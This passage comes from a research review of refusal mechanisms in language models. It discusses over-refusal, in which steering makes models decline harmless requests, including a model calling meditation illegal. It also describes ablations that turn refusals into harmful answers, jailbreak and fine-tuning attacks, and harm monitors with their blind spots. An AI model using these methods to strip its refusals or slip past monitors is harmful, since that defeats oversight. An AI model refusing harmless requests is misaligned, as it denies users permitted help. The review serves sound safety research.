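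The same sentences had broadly similar effects in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the same teacher. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both students learned to associate particular openings with particular outcomes, and that imitating traces may produce reasoning with "the form of deliberation without its full function". They did not test the teacher, so the pattern could also come from something else the two students share.

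*First Token Matters* reports an even simpler intervention on the same two models. The researchers made the trace begin with a safety-related word or phrase and measured how often the models gave harmful answers to StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests.

| Change at the start of the trace | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 37.4% |
| One safety-related word | 20.1% | 4.5% |
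| A sentence of eight tokens about safety | 24.6% | 10.5% |
| Refusal direction added at the first token | 15.0% | 7.4% |

One word worked at least as well as the whole sentence, although it contains no argument and doesn't refer to the request. The word may have set a topic that the rest of the trace continued. The result shows that a change to the trace can lead to a refusal without supplying a reason for it, though the rest of the trace could still have included real reasoning about harm.

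The interventions also made the models more cautious in general. On XSTest, the eight-token sentence raised over-refusal from 5.2% to 22.4% in the Llama model and from 13.2% to 38.0% in the Qwen model. So part of the reduction in harmful answers came with more refusals of harmless requests, as with most of the safety interventions that Ri and colleagues tested.

A trace can also contain false reasons. The forum post *When a reasoning model uses CoT as a tool* describes a GPT-OSS model that reached a refusal by inventing policy violations. Its trace resembles what deliberative alignment is supposed to produce, with rules, an application of the rules and a conclusion, but this does not establish that the rules caused the refusal.

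### The refusal cliff

Reasoning models also sometimes recognise a harmful request, discuss it at length and then comply. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* attributes many of these failures to the last few tokens before the answer. The researchers trained a probe on the last layer to estimate how likely the model was to refuse, then applied it to every token in the prompt and reasoning trace. In poorly aligned models, the probe's refusal score rose, stayed high through most of the trace and then collapsed at the fixed tokens that close it, a drop the researchers call the refusal cliff.

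Models that refused harmful requests more reliably, including Phi-4-Reasoning and a Qwen3 reasoning model, had little or no cliff, and their scores sometimes rose at the end. This makes it less likely that the closing tokens lower the score regardless of what the model is about to do.

The high score earlier in the trace is harder to interpret. The researchers trained the probe only on the last token of each training sequence, so a score of 0.9 in the middle of a trace need not mean that the model would refuse 90% of the time. The refusals in the training data also came from harmful requests and the compliant answers from ordinary conversations, so the probe could give a high score to any text about a harmful subject.

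The high scores may therefore mean that the model had recognised the harm and was still writing about it, but had not formed an intention to refuse. If so, the cliff marks the point where the trace ends and the probe starts to measure what the model will do next. The researchers say that refusal intentions exist throughout and something suppresses them at the end. Supporting that would require a probe that can distinguish harmful requests the model will refuse from harmful requests it will answer.

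Their intervention depends less on what the probe measures. They estimated how much each attention head raised or lowered the refusal score at the cliff, and found that a small number of heads, mostly in deeper layers, lowered it strongly. Setting the output of about 3% of heads to zero brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%. Before the intervention, the two DeepSeek models they later fine-tuned gave harmful answers to 31% to 32% of requests on JailbreakBench, a set of direct harmful requests, and to 19% and 38% on WildJailbreak.

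Those heads evidently helped the models comply. But the ablation tests covered only harmful prompts, so they can't show whether the heads suppress refusal specifically or support answering in general. In the second case, removing them would make the models refuse harmless requests too. The researchers also warn that other parts of a model can compensate for missing heads, and that removing too many can make its output collapse.

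They then used the size of the cliff to choose training examples:

misalignment score = highest refusal score during the trace − refusal score at the end

Fine-tuning on the 700 examples with the highest scores reduced harmful answers on JailbreakBench from 32.0% to 5.0% in the Llama-based model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in the Qwen-based one. Training on the full set of about 40,000 examples reduced them to 2.5% and 1.0%. A small amount of training was evidently enough to turn many of these answers into refusals. The other selection methods tested used at least 5,600 examples, so the results do not show whether 700 randomly chosen examples would have worked almost as well.

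### A drop at the start or at the end?

*First Token Matters* and *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* study some of the same models but differ on where in the reasoning trace the refusal signal drops. *First Token Matters* reports a drop at the first token a reasoning model writes, while *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* reports that the signal stays high until the last tokens.

The two signals are different measurements. *First Token Matters* takes a refusal vector for each layer from an ordinary chat model in the same family. It then computes how far the reasoning model's activation h extends along the vector v at each token t, and averages over the L layers:

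S(t) = (1/L) Σ h(ℓ, t) · v(ℓ)

While the models read a harmful prompt, this score was similar in the reasoning model and its chat counterpart. At the first generated token, it stayed high in the chat model but fell sharply in the reasoning model. The gap widened in all three pairs tested, but much less in the 7B Qwen pair.

At that token, however, the chat model is starting its refusal, while the reasoning model is starting a reasoning trace. The fall in the score may partly reflect this difference in task, and the score also fell on harmless prompts in the Llama-based reasoning model.

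The late layers' preference for "Okay" supports this interpretation because it appeared both in traces that ended in refusals and in those that ended in harmful answers. An opening "Okay" is therefore not a sign of compliance.

The first token still has a causal effect, since changing it altered how often the models gave harmful answers. The effect of an added token also depended on its position. When the researchers trained a single artificial token to make the Llama-based model safer and placed it at the start of the trace, the rate of harmful answers fell from 37.3% to 2.2%. With a token trained the same way for the start of the user's prompt, the rate was 41.9%. The researchers did not test later positions in the trace, so other points may work as well as the first.

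Changes at either the start or end of the reasoning trace can restore refusals in the same family of models, so neither experiment identifies a single place where the refusal is lost. A word at the start can affect everything the model writes afterwards, and removing attention heads can change how the model uses the finished trace.

### Refusing with an empty trace

If reasoning mostly helped models to recognise harm, they should refuse harmful requests more often with reasoning on. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, found the opposite in four Qwen3 models. The figures are the shares of harmful requests that led to harmful answers:

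| Model | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.9% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.7% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14.1% | 7.4% |

Yan and colleagues read the traces and suggest that the models' reasoning came to focus on how to carry out the request and stopped addressing whether to do so. This is consistent with Ri and colleagues' finding that Qwen3-8B complies more when it reasons. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* provides similar evidence from other models, in which cutting the trace short made the cliff smaller and refusals more common.

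When a user turns reasoning off, the Qwen3 chat format still contains an empty reasoning section. In Qwen3-4B, Yan and colleagues found attention heads that attended strongly to this empty section just before the first word of a reply to a harmful request. With reasoning on, one of these heads attended instead to the token that introduces the assistant's turn. Most of the influential heads were in the lower layers.

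Yan and colleagues propose that these heads support refusal by directing attention away from text that might rationalise an answer. With reasoning turned off, removing the heads lowered a probe's refusal score more than removing random heads did, so these heads contribute to a signal associated with refusal. But the published comparison doesn't measure the model's replies, so it doesn't show how many refusals would have become answers.

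The empty section may also matter because of its position between the request and the answer. Leong and colleagues found that in ordinary chat models, control tokens there can collect a summary of the prompt. Attention heads that use this summary would appear to focus on an empty space. Replacing the section with other fixed text of the same length would test whether its emptiness matters.

The style of reasoning also affects refusals. Yan and colleagues identified three effort-saving habits: looking for easy confirmation of a first response, relying on familiar options, and settling for partial compliance with instructions. When they prompted eight models to reason in these ways, harmful answers rose by about 10% on average compared with versions told to avoid the habits.

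Training had a similar effect even when the examples had nothing to do with safety. The researchers fine-tuned the same eight models on mathematics problems with two sets of worked solutions of similar length. Solutions with the effort-saving habits raised the rate of harmful answers in every model, though by only 0.3 percentage points in the smallest. Solutions without those habits lowered the rate in five of the eight. A habit learned in one subject can change how a model handles harmful requests, which would be surprising if refusal were triggered independently of reasoning. However, training changes weights throughout the model, so some of the effect may not depend on the written reasoning.

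### How a predictable refusal can depend on the trace

These experiments may seem to contradict the finding that a probe can predict most refusals before the trace begins. They don't, because predicting an outcome and testing what it depends on are different tasks. The probability of a refusal is an average over all the traces that the model might write:

P(refusal | prompt) = Σ P(trace | prompt) × P(refusal | prompt, trace)

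Suppose that, for some request, 95% of the traces a model writes conclude that the request breaks a rule, and the model then refuses 99% of the time. The other 5% conclude that the request is acceptable, and the model then refuses only 10% of the time. The overall probability of refusal is

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.9455

Someone who saw only the prompt could predict a refusal and be right about 95% of the time. Yet replacing a trace of the first kind with one of the second would cut the chance of refusal from 99% to 10%. The outcome still depends on the trace, and it is predictable from the prompt because the model nearly always writes the first kind.

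A probe at the first token is meant to estimate the left side of the equation. Supplying a trace reveals the last term on the right, often for a trace the model would almost never write on its own. In the same model, GPT-OSS-20B, Ri and colleagues could predict most refusals from the first token, and Reblitz-Richardson could reverse some of the most consistent refusals with supplied text.

In the same model, Yamaguchi and colleagues found that fixing the whole trace left almost no variation in the answer's compliance score, which had an average standard deviation of 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is partly because a finished trace often includes a statement of what the model will do. Once the model has written that it must refuse, little about the answer is left open, whether it reached that conclusion by weighing reasons or was heading towards it from the start.

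So the trace can affect the answer even if the decision originates earlier. The model's state at the end of the prompt may determine what kind of trace it writes, and that trace may then lead the model to refuse or comply. The steering results in *Beyond a Single Direction* suggest that both steps matter. Changing the internal state had its largest effect when the model could write a new trace, and a much smaller effect when the old trace stayed in place.

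Experiments with supplied traces show how reasoning can affect a model's answer, but they provide little evidence of how often a model changes its own mind. Ri and colleagues found that most changes of stance that arose naturally had no detectable effect on the answer. One reason may be that a model seldom produces arguments as one-sided as those researchers supply. Another may be that its early assessment of the request influences which arguments it writes, so the trace tends to support the response that was already likely.

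Reasoning can most affect a refusal when the same prompt leads to different kinds of reasoning trace, as with the prompts that Yamaguchi and colleagues selected. Even then, only the gradual shifts they saw in GPT-OSS-20B look like deliberation. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the sentence that settled the outcome could be one of several near-paraphrases, sampled by chance.

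## Can refusals that read the same be told apart inside the model?

Suppose a user asks a chat model to kill a frozen process on a computer, and the model replies, "I can't help with that." The model may have misread the request as one to hurt someone. It may have reacted to the word "kill" without representing any harm. It may have no access to the computer. Or it may refuse any short command because its training paired short commands with refusals so often. The reply reads the same in all four cases, so nobody can identify the cause from the reply alone.

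Researchers could use a model's internal activity to tell apart refusals that read the same, and they have already separated some kinds of refusal this way in open models. But the evidence that these kinds look different inside the model is much stronger than the evidence that they have different causes.

### What would count as telling them apart

A fair comparison needs refusals with the same wording. If one refusal starts with "I cannot provide" and another with "As an AI", a classifier could tell them apart by detecting the words the model is about to write, even if both refusals had the same cause.

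The measure should also predict the cause of refusals on new prompts where the researcher has controlled that cause. For example, a researcher could test for a surface cue by replacing the alarming word while keeping the meaning. The predictions have to be more accurate than those of a classifier given only the text of the prompt, because anyone can distinguish a request for a weapon from a request for a drawing without looking inside a model.

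The strongest test is a double dissociation, in which one intervention removes one kind of refusal and spares another, while a second intervention does the opposite. The percentages in this table are invented:

| Features removed | Harmful requests refused | Impossible requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Set A | 20% | 95% |
| Set B | 90% | 15% |

Removing set B ends more of the refusals of impossible requests than of the others, and removing set A does the reverse. This is hard to explain with a single mechanism. Both interventions are necessary because the result for set B alone might only mean that refusals of impossible requests are easier to remove. In that case, removing set A should also end more of them than of the others.

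This pattern could still be misleading if the two groups of requests differ in topic. If set A helped the model recognise weapons and set B helped it recognise drugs, removing either set would affect only requests on that topic, even though the model refused both groups for the same reason.

### A refusal that depends on the date

The reason a model gives for refusing can differ from what the refusal depends on. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions. The model refused 147 of them, nearly always saying that its knowledge ended in 2023. All 147 were about events after that cutoff, and nearly every question about such events included a year. The model refused no questions about earlier events, though it answered 156 of them wrongly.

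So not knowing the answer was not enough to make this model refuse. The question also seems to have needed a recent date, and even then the model did not always refuse, since it gave wrong answers to 246 of the later questions. Changing only the year in each question would directly test whether the date affects refusal.

Kazei also trained a probe to separate refusals from wrong answers and compared it with classifiers that saw only the question. On questions about recent events, the probe was 9.6 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier, so the model's activations contained information about the coming refusal that the classifiers could not get from the question. Much of that information was about how the refusal would be worded. When Kazei applied the model's output step to the probe's direction, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as", the word that opened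 most of the refusals. A probe like this might therefore separate two kinds of refusal merely because they begin with different words.

### Eleven kinds of refusal, one trade-off

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* makes the broadest comparison, covering eleven categories of requests. These include requests for hate speech, professional advice or help with crimes, requests that treat the model as a person, requests that need an ability it lacks, and requests too incomplete to answer. For each category, the researchers computed a difference-in-means direction from 32 requests that called for a refusal and 32 harmless ones.

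In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the directions for crime and hate speech had a cosine similarity of 0.92, while those for general safety and incomplete requests had a similarity of 0.13. Directions from different samples of the same category had an average similarity of at least 0.95, so sampling noise does not explain the differences.

Ten of the eleven directions were computed from the same pool of harmless prompts, which makes their similarities harder to interpret. Suppose two categories have average activations of (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles, and the harmless average is (−1, −1). Subtracting the harmless average gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), which have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Some of the measured similarity may therefore come from the shared harmless prompts. The differences between directions come from the refused requests, which vary in content as well as in the reason for refusal.

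Despite these angles, adding any of the eleven directions made Gemma refuse more harmful and harmless requests alike. At the highest strength, it refused 92% to 100% of harmful requests and 93% to 100% of harmless ones. Those results say little about how similar the directions are, since any intervention that makes a model refuse everything ends up there. Results at lower strengths are more informative:

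| Direction added to Gemma | Strength | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 30 | 98% | 66% |
| Hate speech | 30 | 98% | 65% |
| Treating the model as a person | 30 | 95% | 38% |
| Treating the model as a person | 60 | 100% | 66% |
| Missing ability | 60 | 95% | 69% |

The directions had quite different effects at equal strength, but the direction for treating the model as a person had almost the same result at strength 60 as the crime direction had at 30. The directions seem to produce roughly the same trade-off, but at different strengths. The absolute rates need some caution, because over-refusal was 20% to 29% at the lowest strength, although the researchers built the test set so that over-refusal would start at 50%.

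### How different directions can have the same effect

The eleven directions could have the same effect on whether the model refuses but different effects on how it words the refusal, because even directions at right angles can act through one shared component. In a hypothetical example, an activation has three coordinates: a general tendency to refuse, a tendency to mention harm, and a tendency to mention the model's limits. The crime direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the missing-ability direction is (0.3, 0, 0.95), so their cosine similarity is only about 0.18. Adding the first at strength 30 raises the general tendency by 0.6 × 30 = 18, and adding the second at strength 60 raises it by the same amount, 0.3 × 60 = 18, so the model becomes equally likely to refuse in both cases.

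Results from sparse autoencoders offer some support for this picture. The researchers ranked latents by how much more often they were active on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones, and kept the top 1,000 for each category. At layer 20 of Gemma, 893 latents appeared on all eleven lists. That overlap may be inflated, because the lists are long. Only about 91 latents are active at a time in an autoencoder of this size at that layer, and the lower part of each list may contain latents that hardly distinguish refusals. Steering with ten latents per category also raised refusal of harmful and harmless requests together, which is better evidence.

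Other latents were specific to a category, such as harassment, drawing or transcribing audio. Their names can be misleading. GPT-4 labelled one latent as requests for malware when given examples about crime, but as requests to transcribe attached media when given examples about missing abilities.

The directions also changed the reason the model gave for refusing. The researchers steered Gemma on 25 harmful requests that it already refused. With the direction for treating the model as a person, Gemma cited its own nature or limits in every refusal. With the direction for incomplete requests, it treated the request as unclear in 76% of refusals, and with the crime direction, it cited safety or ethics in 88%. The effect was weaker in the other two models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B, where safety was still the most common reason (48% and 64%) with the direction for treating the model as a person.

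These directions might reflect the topic of the prompts and not the type of refusal. To check, the researchers rewrote the prompts to keep the topic but change the reason to refuse, then recomputed the direction. One rewrite turned unsafe requests into requests for something the model can't do. Steering with the new direction raised the number of refusals that cited the model's limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Of the other five rewrites, two did not move refusals towards the new reason, and three produced changes small enough to be due to chance. So topic is not the whole explanation, but the evidence comes mainly from one rewrite.

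### Removing one kind of refusal and sparing another

The same researchers removed a safety direction from Gemma and tested the model on prompts it had always refused. Refusals fell to between 0% and 15% in the seven safety and policy categories, and to between 34% and 45% in the four categories for other reasons, such as missing abilities and unclear requests. The direction matters more for safety refusals, but removing it also ended more than half of the others.

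A double dissociation would also need a direction whose removal ends the non-safety refusals and leaves the safety refusals in place. In Gemma, removing any of the four non-safety directions ended fewer than 5% of the non-safety refusals. In Llama-3-8B, removing one non-safety direction ended 50% of non-safety refusals and 7% of safety refusals. However, non-safety refusals may simply be easier to remove in this model, since removing the hate speech direction also ended more of them (37%) than of the safety refusals (10%). Llama may not have refused some of the non-safety prompts even before any direction was removed, because the researchers appear to have selected the test prompts by what a Qwen model refused.

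Refusals can also survive ablation because the direction was estimated badly. When two directions were computed from different selections of prompts in the same dataset, one removed 2% of Gemma's refusals and the other removed 76%.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* comes closer to a double dissociation. It compares harmful requests with questions about the model's own hidden instructions, which Gemma-2-9B-IT also declines. The researchers found 250 latents associated with each group and removed one set at a time at layer 20:

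| Latents removed | Harmful requests refused | Questions about its instructions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful-request set | 55% | 100% |
| Own-instructions set | 95% | 35% |

Removing random latents changed nothing. The pattern resembles the invented one, though with no more than 20 prompts per group.

However, these percentages come from a classifier that looks for refusal phrases. A judge model also scored each answer's compliance from 0 to 5. Removing the harmful-request set made the model comply more with harmful requests, raising the score by 0.85 (95% interval 0.30 to 1.50). Removing the own-instructions set raised the score on questions about the model's instructions by only 0.20, and the interval (−0.15 to 0.55) includes zero. The model mostly replaced formal refusals with deflections on these questions, so this removal mainly changed how it declined.

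### Where the two kinds of refusal overlap

At layer 31 of 42, the two kinds of refusal were no longer separate. Removing the harmful-request set there raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.75 and with questions about the model's instructions by 0.65. It also changed the remaining refusals from first-person statements such as "I cannot provide instructions" to impersonal warnings about danger.

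The researchers considered whether Gemma has two separate refusal mechanisms or two detectors that feed a shared process for refusing. They favour separate mechanisms because removing the two sets had different effects at different layers. At layer 9, for instance, only removing the own-instructions set had a noticeable effect. But the overlap at layer 31 fits a shared process at least as well, since removing part of that process should affect both kinds of refusal. They tested only three layers, too few to show where the two paths might join.

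They also showed that a refusal's wording can change while the model keeps refusing. They added a direction for harmful requests at layer 20 while Gemma responded to ten questions about its own instructions. Words and phrases about harm rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, and the model still refused more than 80% of the time. With random directions, the rate of harm-related words and phrases was at most 2.16. When asked for the text of its safety guidelines, Gemma normally introduced itself as an AI assistant, but with the harmful-request direction added, it said it could not provide information that might harm others.

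Some of this rise comes from stock phrases, because the word list includes "I cannot provide". The reverse intervention had a much smaller effect, raising phrases about being a language model in refusals of harmful requests from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. The stronger effect also appeared in the smaller Gemma-2-2B, but only in a narrower range of layers and strengths. Given these results and the steering results across eleven categories, a model's stated reason is poor evidence of why it refused.

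### Features that stay inactive until others are removed

Redundancy makes all these ablations harder to interpret. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, searched for sets of sparse autoencoder latents whose removal turned refusals of harmful requests into harmful answers. They tested 861 such requests on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. With the sets they found removed, Llama gave harmful answers to about 70% of the requests and Gemma to 33%. Removing equal numbers of random active latents had almost no effect.

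In these sets, 77 of the 110 latents in Llama and 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma were inactive on the prompts in question. When Prakash and colleagues removed only the active latents, the number of harmful answers fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma, although keeping the inactive ones should have made no difference. They conclude that the inactive latents switch on when others are removed and help to restore the refusal.

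That explains why removing them mattered, but it doesn't show that they are backup detectors of harm. In Llama, about 72% of these latents switched on at the marker that opens the text, which comes before the request, so they must have been responding to the ablation and not to the request. Many of the latents are labeled as relating to punctuation or programming, which also suggests that the ablation disturbed the model in a general way.

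At least some of these latents can influence refusal, though. When Prakash and colleagues raised the latents' activity in Gemma, the model answered a question about the benefits of meditation by warning that meditation was potentially harmful. At higher settings, it said meditation was illegal and refused to answer. In Llama, the same intervention produced only garbled text with an occasional "no".

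In a double dissociation, redundancy mainly makes it harder to interpret the cases where refusal survives. If removing a set of features leaves 95% of refusals in place, those refusals may never have depended on the features, or other features may have taken over after the removal. One way to check is to record which latents switch on after the ablation and then remove those as well.

### The same skill from different training

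Models trained in different ways could also produce similar refusals through different mechanisms. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* compares three training methods on the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. One version of each model learned to imitate answers, another learned from answers that included written reasoning about safety, and a third learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

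In all three models, the refusal directions from imitation and preference training were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from training on reasoning. Patching showed that the components affecting refusal also differed by training method. In Llama, the largest effect after imitation training came from an attention head in layer 30 that opposed refusal (−0.33). After training on reasoning, it came from an MLP in layer 31 that promoted refusal (+0.90). After preference training, the effect was spread over many MLPs.

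In Gemma, imitation and preference training both gave many components similar positive effects on refusal, between 0.24 and 0.47. Training on reasoning produced uneven effects, with an MLP in layer 39 opposing refusal (−0.44) and another in layer 37 promoting it (+0.25). In Qwen, MLPs dominated whatever the training method, so the base model matters as well.

The broad contrast between reasoning and the other methods is more convincing than the lists of components. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the ranking of components in Gemma was stable for the reasoning version (correlation 0.93) but not for the imitation (0.45) or preference training (0.39) versions. They also ran the same Gemma model twice under matched conditions, and 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance. They used the same random seed for training, so the comparison does not show how much two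 models trained the same way would differ.

The training sets also differed in size, with 11,179 prompts for preference training and about 20,000 for the other methods. The reasoning version starts its answers with reasoning, while the patching scores compare refusing and complying words, so part of the contrast may come from the form of the answer. To isolate the mechanism, the researchers would need to compare the models only where they refuse in the same words.

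### Do different directions mean different causes?

The blog post *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell* describes two nearly perpendicular directions in Gemma, each controlling refusal for a different category. The researchers acknowledge the main objection to separating directions this way, which is that they "cannot yet prove that geometrically distinct components are truly causally distinct". They also point out that the field has no agreed list of the kinds of harm, so any choice of categories to compare is partly arbitrary.

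Kazei obtained three refusal directions in Qwen3-1.7B from a probe, a sparse autoencoder latent, and a search for the vector that best produced a refusing first word. The directions were 50 to 81 degrees apart. On 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, pushing activations far enough along any of them made nearly every answer open like a refusal, and the model went on to refuse about a third of the questions. Supplying the opening words without changing any activations gave about the same refusal rate. The sample is too small to show that the rates are equal, but the simplest explanation is that all three directions led to refusal by changing the first word. If Kazei had computed the directions from three categories of request, the angles between them could easily have been mistaken for evidence of three mechanisms.

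In the same model, one latent for apologies was active in 97% of refusals, but pushing activations along its direction never produced an apology. Kazei did not test whether these directions overlap with those for safety refusals.

Given this objection, the comparison of eleven categories shows that refusals differ in direction and style, but not that they have different causes. Its best causal evidence comes from ablating the safety direction, which affects safety refusals more than other refusals but still affects both. The comparison of training methods goes further by intervening on individual components, but it compares separate models, so it can't show that one model refuses in several ways.

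*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) shows that refusals on topics sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party do not depend entirely on a safety direction. Removing that direction left political refusals in 35% of answers. Removing a direction for political sensitivity eliminated them, and three of the four models gave accurate answers instead. Removing directions for sentiment or formality reduced political refusals by at most 8.3 percentage points. These results provide half of a double dissociation, and the other half would be to show that models still refuse dangerous requests after the political direction is removed.

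Son and colleagues deal most directly with differences in content, comparing refusals for safety with refusals for lack of knowledge. They used matched groups of four prompts and controlled training to separate the refusal signal from the prompt's content and the model's training history. They describe a shared commitment to refuse that later takes a different form for each type of refusal. If so, the best place to look for different causes is before the shared commitment, because later differences may concern only the wording.

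The Gemma study of harmful requests and questions about the model's instructions comes closest to separating causes of refusal within one model. It found that Gemma's refusals of harmful requests depend on features that its refusals to discuss its instructions do not need, at least at layer 20. The result in the other direction mostly reflects phrasing. The two groups also differ in topic, and their normal refusals use different words, so the study does not match wording or content. We therefore cannot tell from it whether, when two refusals of the same request use the same words, one came from a perception of harm and the other from an alarming word.

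## Does the mechanism behind a refusal affect how robust it is?

If two refusals use the same words but have different causes, one might be easier to break than the other. Models represent harm and refusal separately, which helps explain several ways that refusals fail, and defences built on this separation have reduced harmful answers. But most of these defences have not been tested against attackers who knew how they worked, and none of the experiments compares models that refuse the same requests through different mechanisms.

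### What a thin control would predict

If refusal is a simple mechanism that depends on harm recognition but is separate from it, the model should still represent a request as harmful when refusal fails. Defences that read this representation, or tie refusal to it, should prevent many harmful answers. They should also cause little over-refusal, because they use the model's own distinction between harmful and harmless requests. But they should fail when an attack prevents the model from recognising the harm.

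If recognition and refusal instead share much of their mechanism, an attack that disables refusal should damage recognition too. In Reblitz-Richardson's experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, weakening refusal also impaired moral judgement, which suggests that recognition and refusal overlap in at least one model.

### Does the harm signal survive when refusal fails?

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that when fine-tuning on harmful examples removes a model's refusals, the harm signal hardly changes, as we would expect if refusal depended on a thin control. However, Zhao and colleagues report on their project page that the refusal signal hardly changed either. If so, the fine-tuning removed refusals by changing something downstream of the refusal direction, not the direction itself.

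It is also not very surprising that the harm signal survives, since this kind of fine-tuning rewards a model for answering harmful requests, not for ceasing to represent them as harmful. An attacker who wanted to defeat a harm detector could train the model against the signal directly. Zloczower and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Step to the Side* that defences against malicious fine-tuning fail when attackers adapt to them.

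Attacks that change only the prompt give mixed results. *HARC* measured the harm and refusal signals in Llama-3.1-8B during three kinds of successful attack:

| Attack | Harm signal at the end of the request | Refusal signal at the control token | Harm signal in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to play a persona | Active | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewrites the request in other terms | Lower than for harmless requests | Active | Strong |
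| Hides the request in computer code | About as low as for harmless requests | About as low as for harmless requests | Moderate |

At the end of the prompt, only the persona attack fits the simple prediction. With rewritten requests, the model complied even though the refusal signal was active, so that signal was not decisive. In Qwen2.5-7B, persona and rewritten prompts also succeeded, despite producing moderate to high levels of both signals.

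The harm signal returned once the model began to answer. By then, though, the context included the model's own harmful text, which is easier to identify as harmful than a disguised request. The measurement averages the signal over the first 32 tokens of the answer, so it doesn't show that the signal returned early enough for the model to refuse at the start.

### Latent Guard: reading the signal before the answer

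Zhao and colleagues' detector, Latent Guard, takes the activation at the last token of the request and checks whether it is closer to a cluster of harmful requests or a cluster of harmless ones. If the request looks harmful, the system can cut off the answer. The detector can also identify harmless requests that the model would wrongly refuse.

Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of harmful requests framed as persuasion in Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. Zhao and colleagues report that it did particularly well on persuasion and on harmless requests that the model wrongly refused. Across the full set of tests, which also included adversarial suffixes and prompt templates, they make the weaker claim that it is competitive with Llama Guard 3 and better in some cases.

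Accuracy on harmful prompts alone can't show that a detector is good, because one that flagged every prompt would score 100%. A fair comparison sets each detector to the same false-alarm rate on harmless requests. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) made this comparison with Llama-3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B. It found that the monitors worked no better than the model's own behaviour, which here includes the probability that its first word would begin a refusal.

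Latent Guard did catch some harmful requests that the first-word probability missed. When it read the last control token instead of the last token of the request, it flagged 45, 218 and 143 such requests in the three models, counting only those that a phrase list marked as answered. The researchers read the openings of 12 replies to these requests. Two were refusals in unusual words, about half contained hedges or a toned-down answer, and three or four complied outright. So in this small sample, most of the replies were refusals or near-refusals.

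Latent Guard also missed many persuasion prompts, the category in which it had looked strongest. The three models answered 366, 411 and 568 of these harmful requests that both Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3 had missed. This is evidence against the thin-control account for those requests, since Latent Guard should have caught them if the models' harm recognition were intact. But Latent Guard might be a poor way to measure that recognition. The forum post *harmfulness directions in olmo* warns that a harm direction can pick up superficial wording, and that tests on data similar to its training set may not reveal the problem.

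### Any-Depth Alignment: reading the signal during the answer

A request that looks harmless may lead to an obviously harmful answer, so a detector can do better by waiting until part of the answer is written. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, pause the model partway through its answer and insert the control tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn. These tokens can attend to both the request and the answer so far. Leong and colleagues found that control tokens hold a summary of the request, and here they seem to hold one of the answer as well.

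The method has two versions. In one, the model writes up to 20 more tokens after the inserted ones on a separate branch. If it refuses there, the system stops the original answer and returns the refusal. Otherwise, the system discards the branch and the answer continues. The other version applies a linear probe to the inserted tokens' activations and stops the answer if the probe detects harm.

Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on about 30,000 conversations, taking activations every 25 tokens. Its accuracy on held-out conversations exceeded 99.5% across model families. Probes that read the last token of the answer did consistently worse, so the control tokens seem to make the signal easier to read.

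They then tested Gemma 2 9B on harmful requests for which they supplied the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer:

| Defence | Refused on AdvBench | Refused on HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Recovery training, the remedy of Qi and colleagues | 58.1% | 47.0% |
| Control tokens inserted, model continues | 90.8% | 79.2% |
| Control tokens inserted, probe | 100% | 99.7% |

We learn more about the model's own refusal mechanism from the version without a probe. It needs no training, and the model writes the refusal itself, so information about the harm was both present and usable. With the same method, Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model since superseded, refused more than 95% of the time after 500 supplied tokens. Without it, the model refused less than 25% of the time after only 100 supplied tokens.

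The probe could work well even if the model had no tendency to refuse. A DeepSeek model distilled into Qwen often failed to refuse after the inserted tokens, but the probe still detected harm almost every time. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a strong innate safety representation. A simpler explanation is that the model represented what the text was about, and the probe learned from labelled examples which content to stop.

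The monitors added little over-refusal. On XSTest, the probe falsely flagged 0.4% of harmless requests, compared with 1.3% for Llama Guard 4 and 6.2% for the version without a probe. These figures appear to exclude Gemma's own refusals, because it refused 14.0% of the requests without any monitor. Each probe check took about 25 milliseconds, even in long answers.

The harm signal also survived fine-tuning here. After 1,000 steps of training on ordinary instructions, the probe still stopped more than 99% of harmful answers with 100 supplied tokens. By contrast, only 50 such steps had cut the recovery-trained model's refusals from 90% to 10%. After training on harmful examples, the probe still stopped about 90% of harmful answers in Gemma 2 and nearly all in Llama 2.

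The probe also reduced the success of four kinds of prompt attack on Gemma from more than 50% to 2%. An attack counted as a failure if any check stopped the answer, so some harmful text could appear first. The attacks were not designed to evade the probe. Either version works only if an operator controls the software, because someone running an open model could switch the checks off.

### HARC: training harm and refusal to move together

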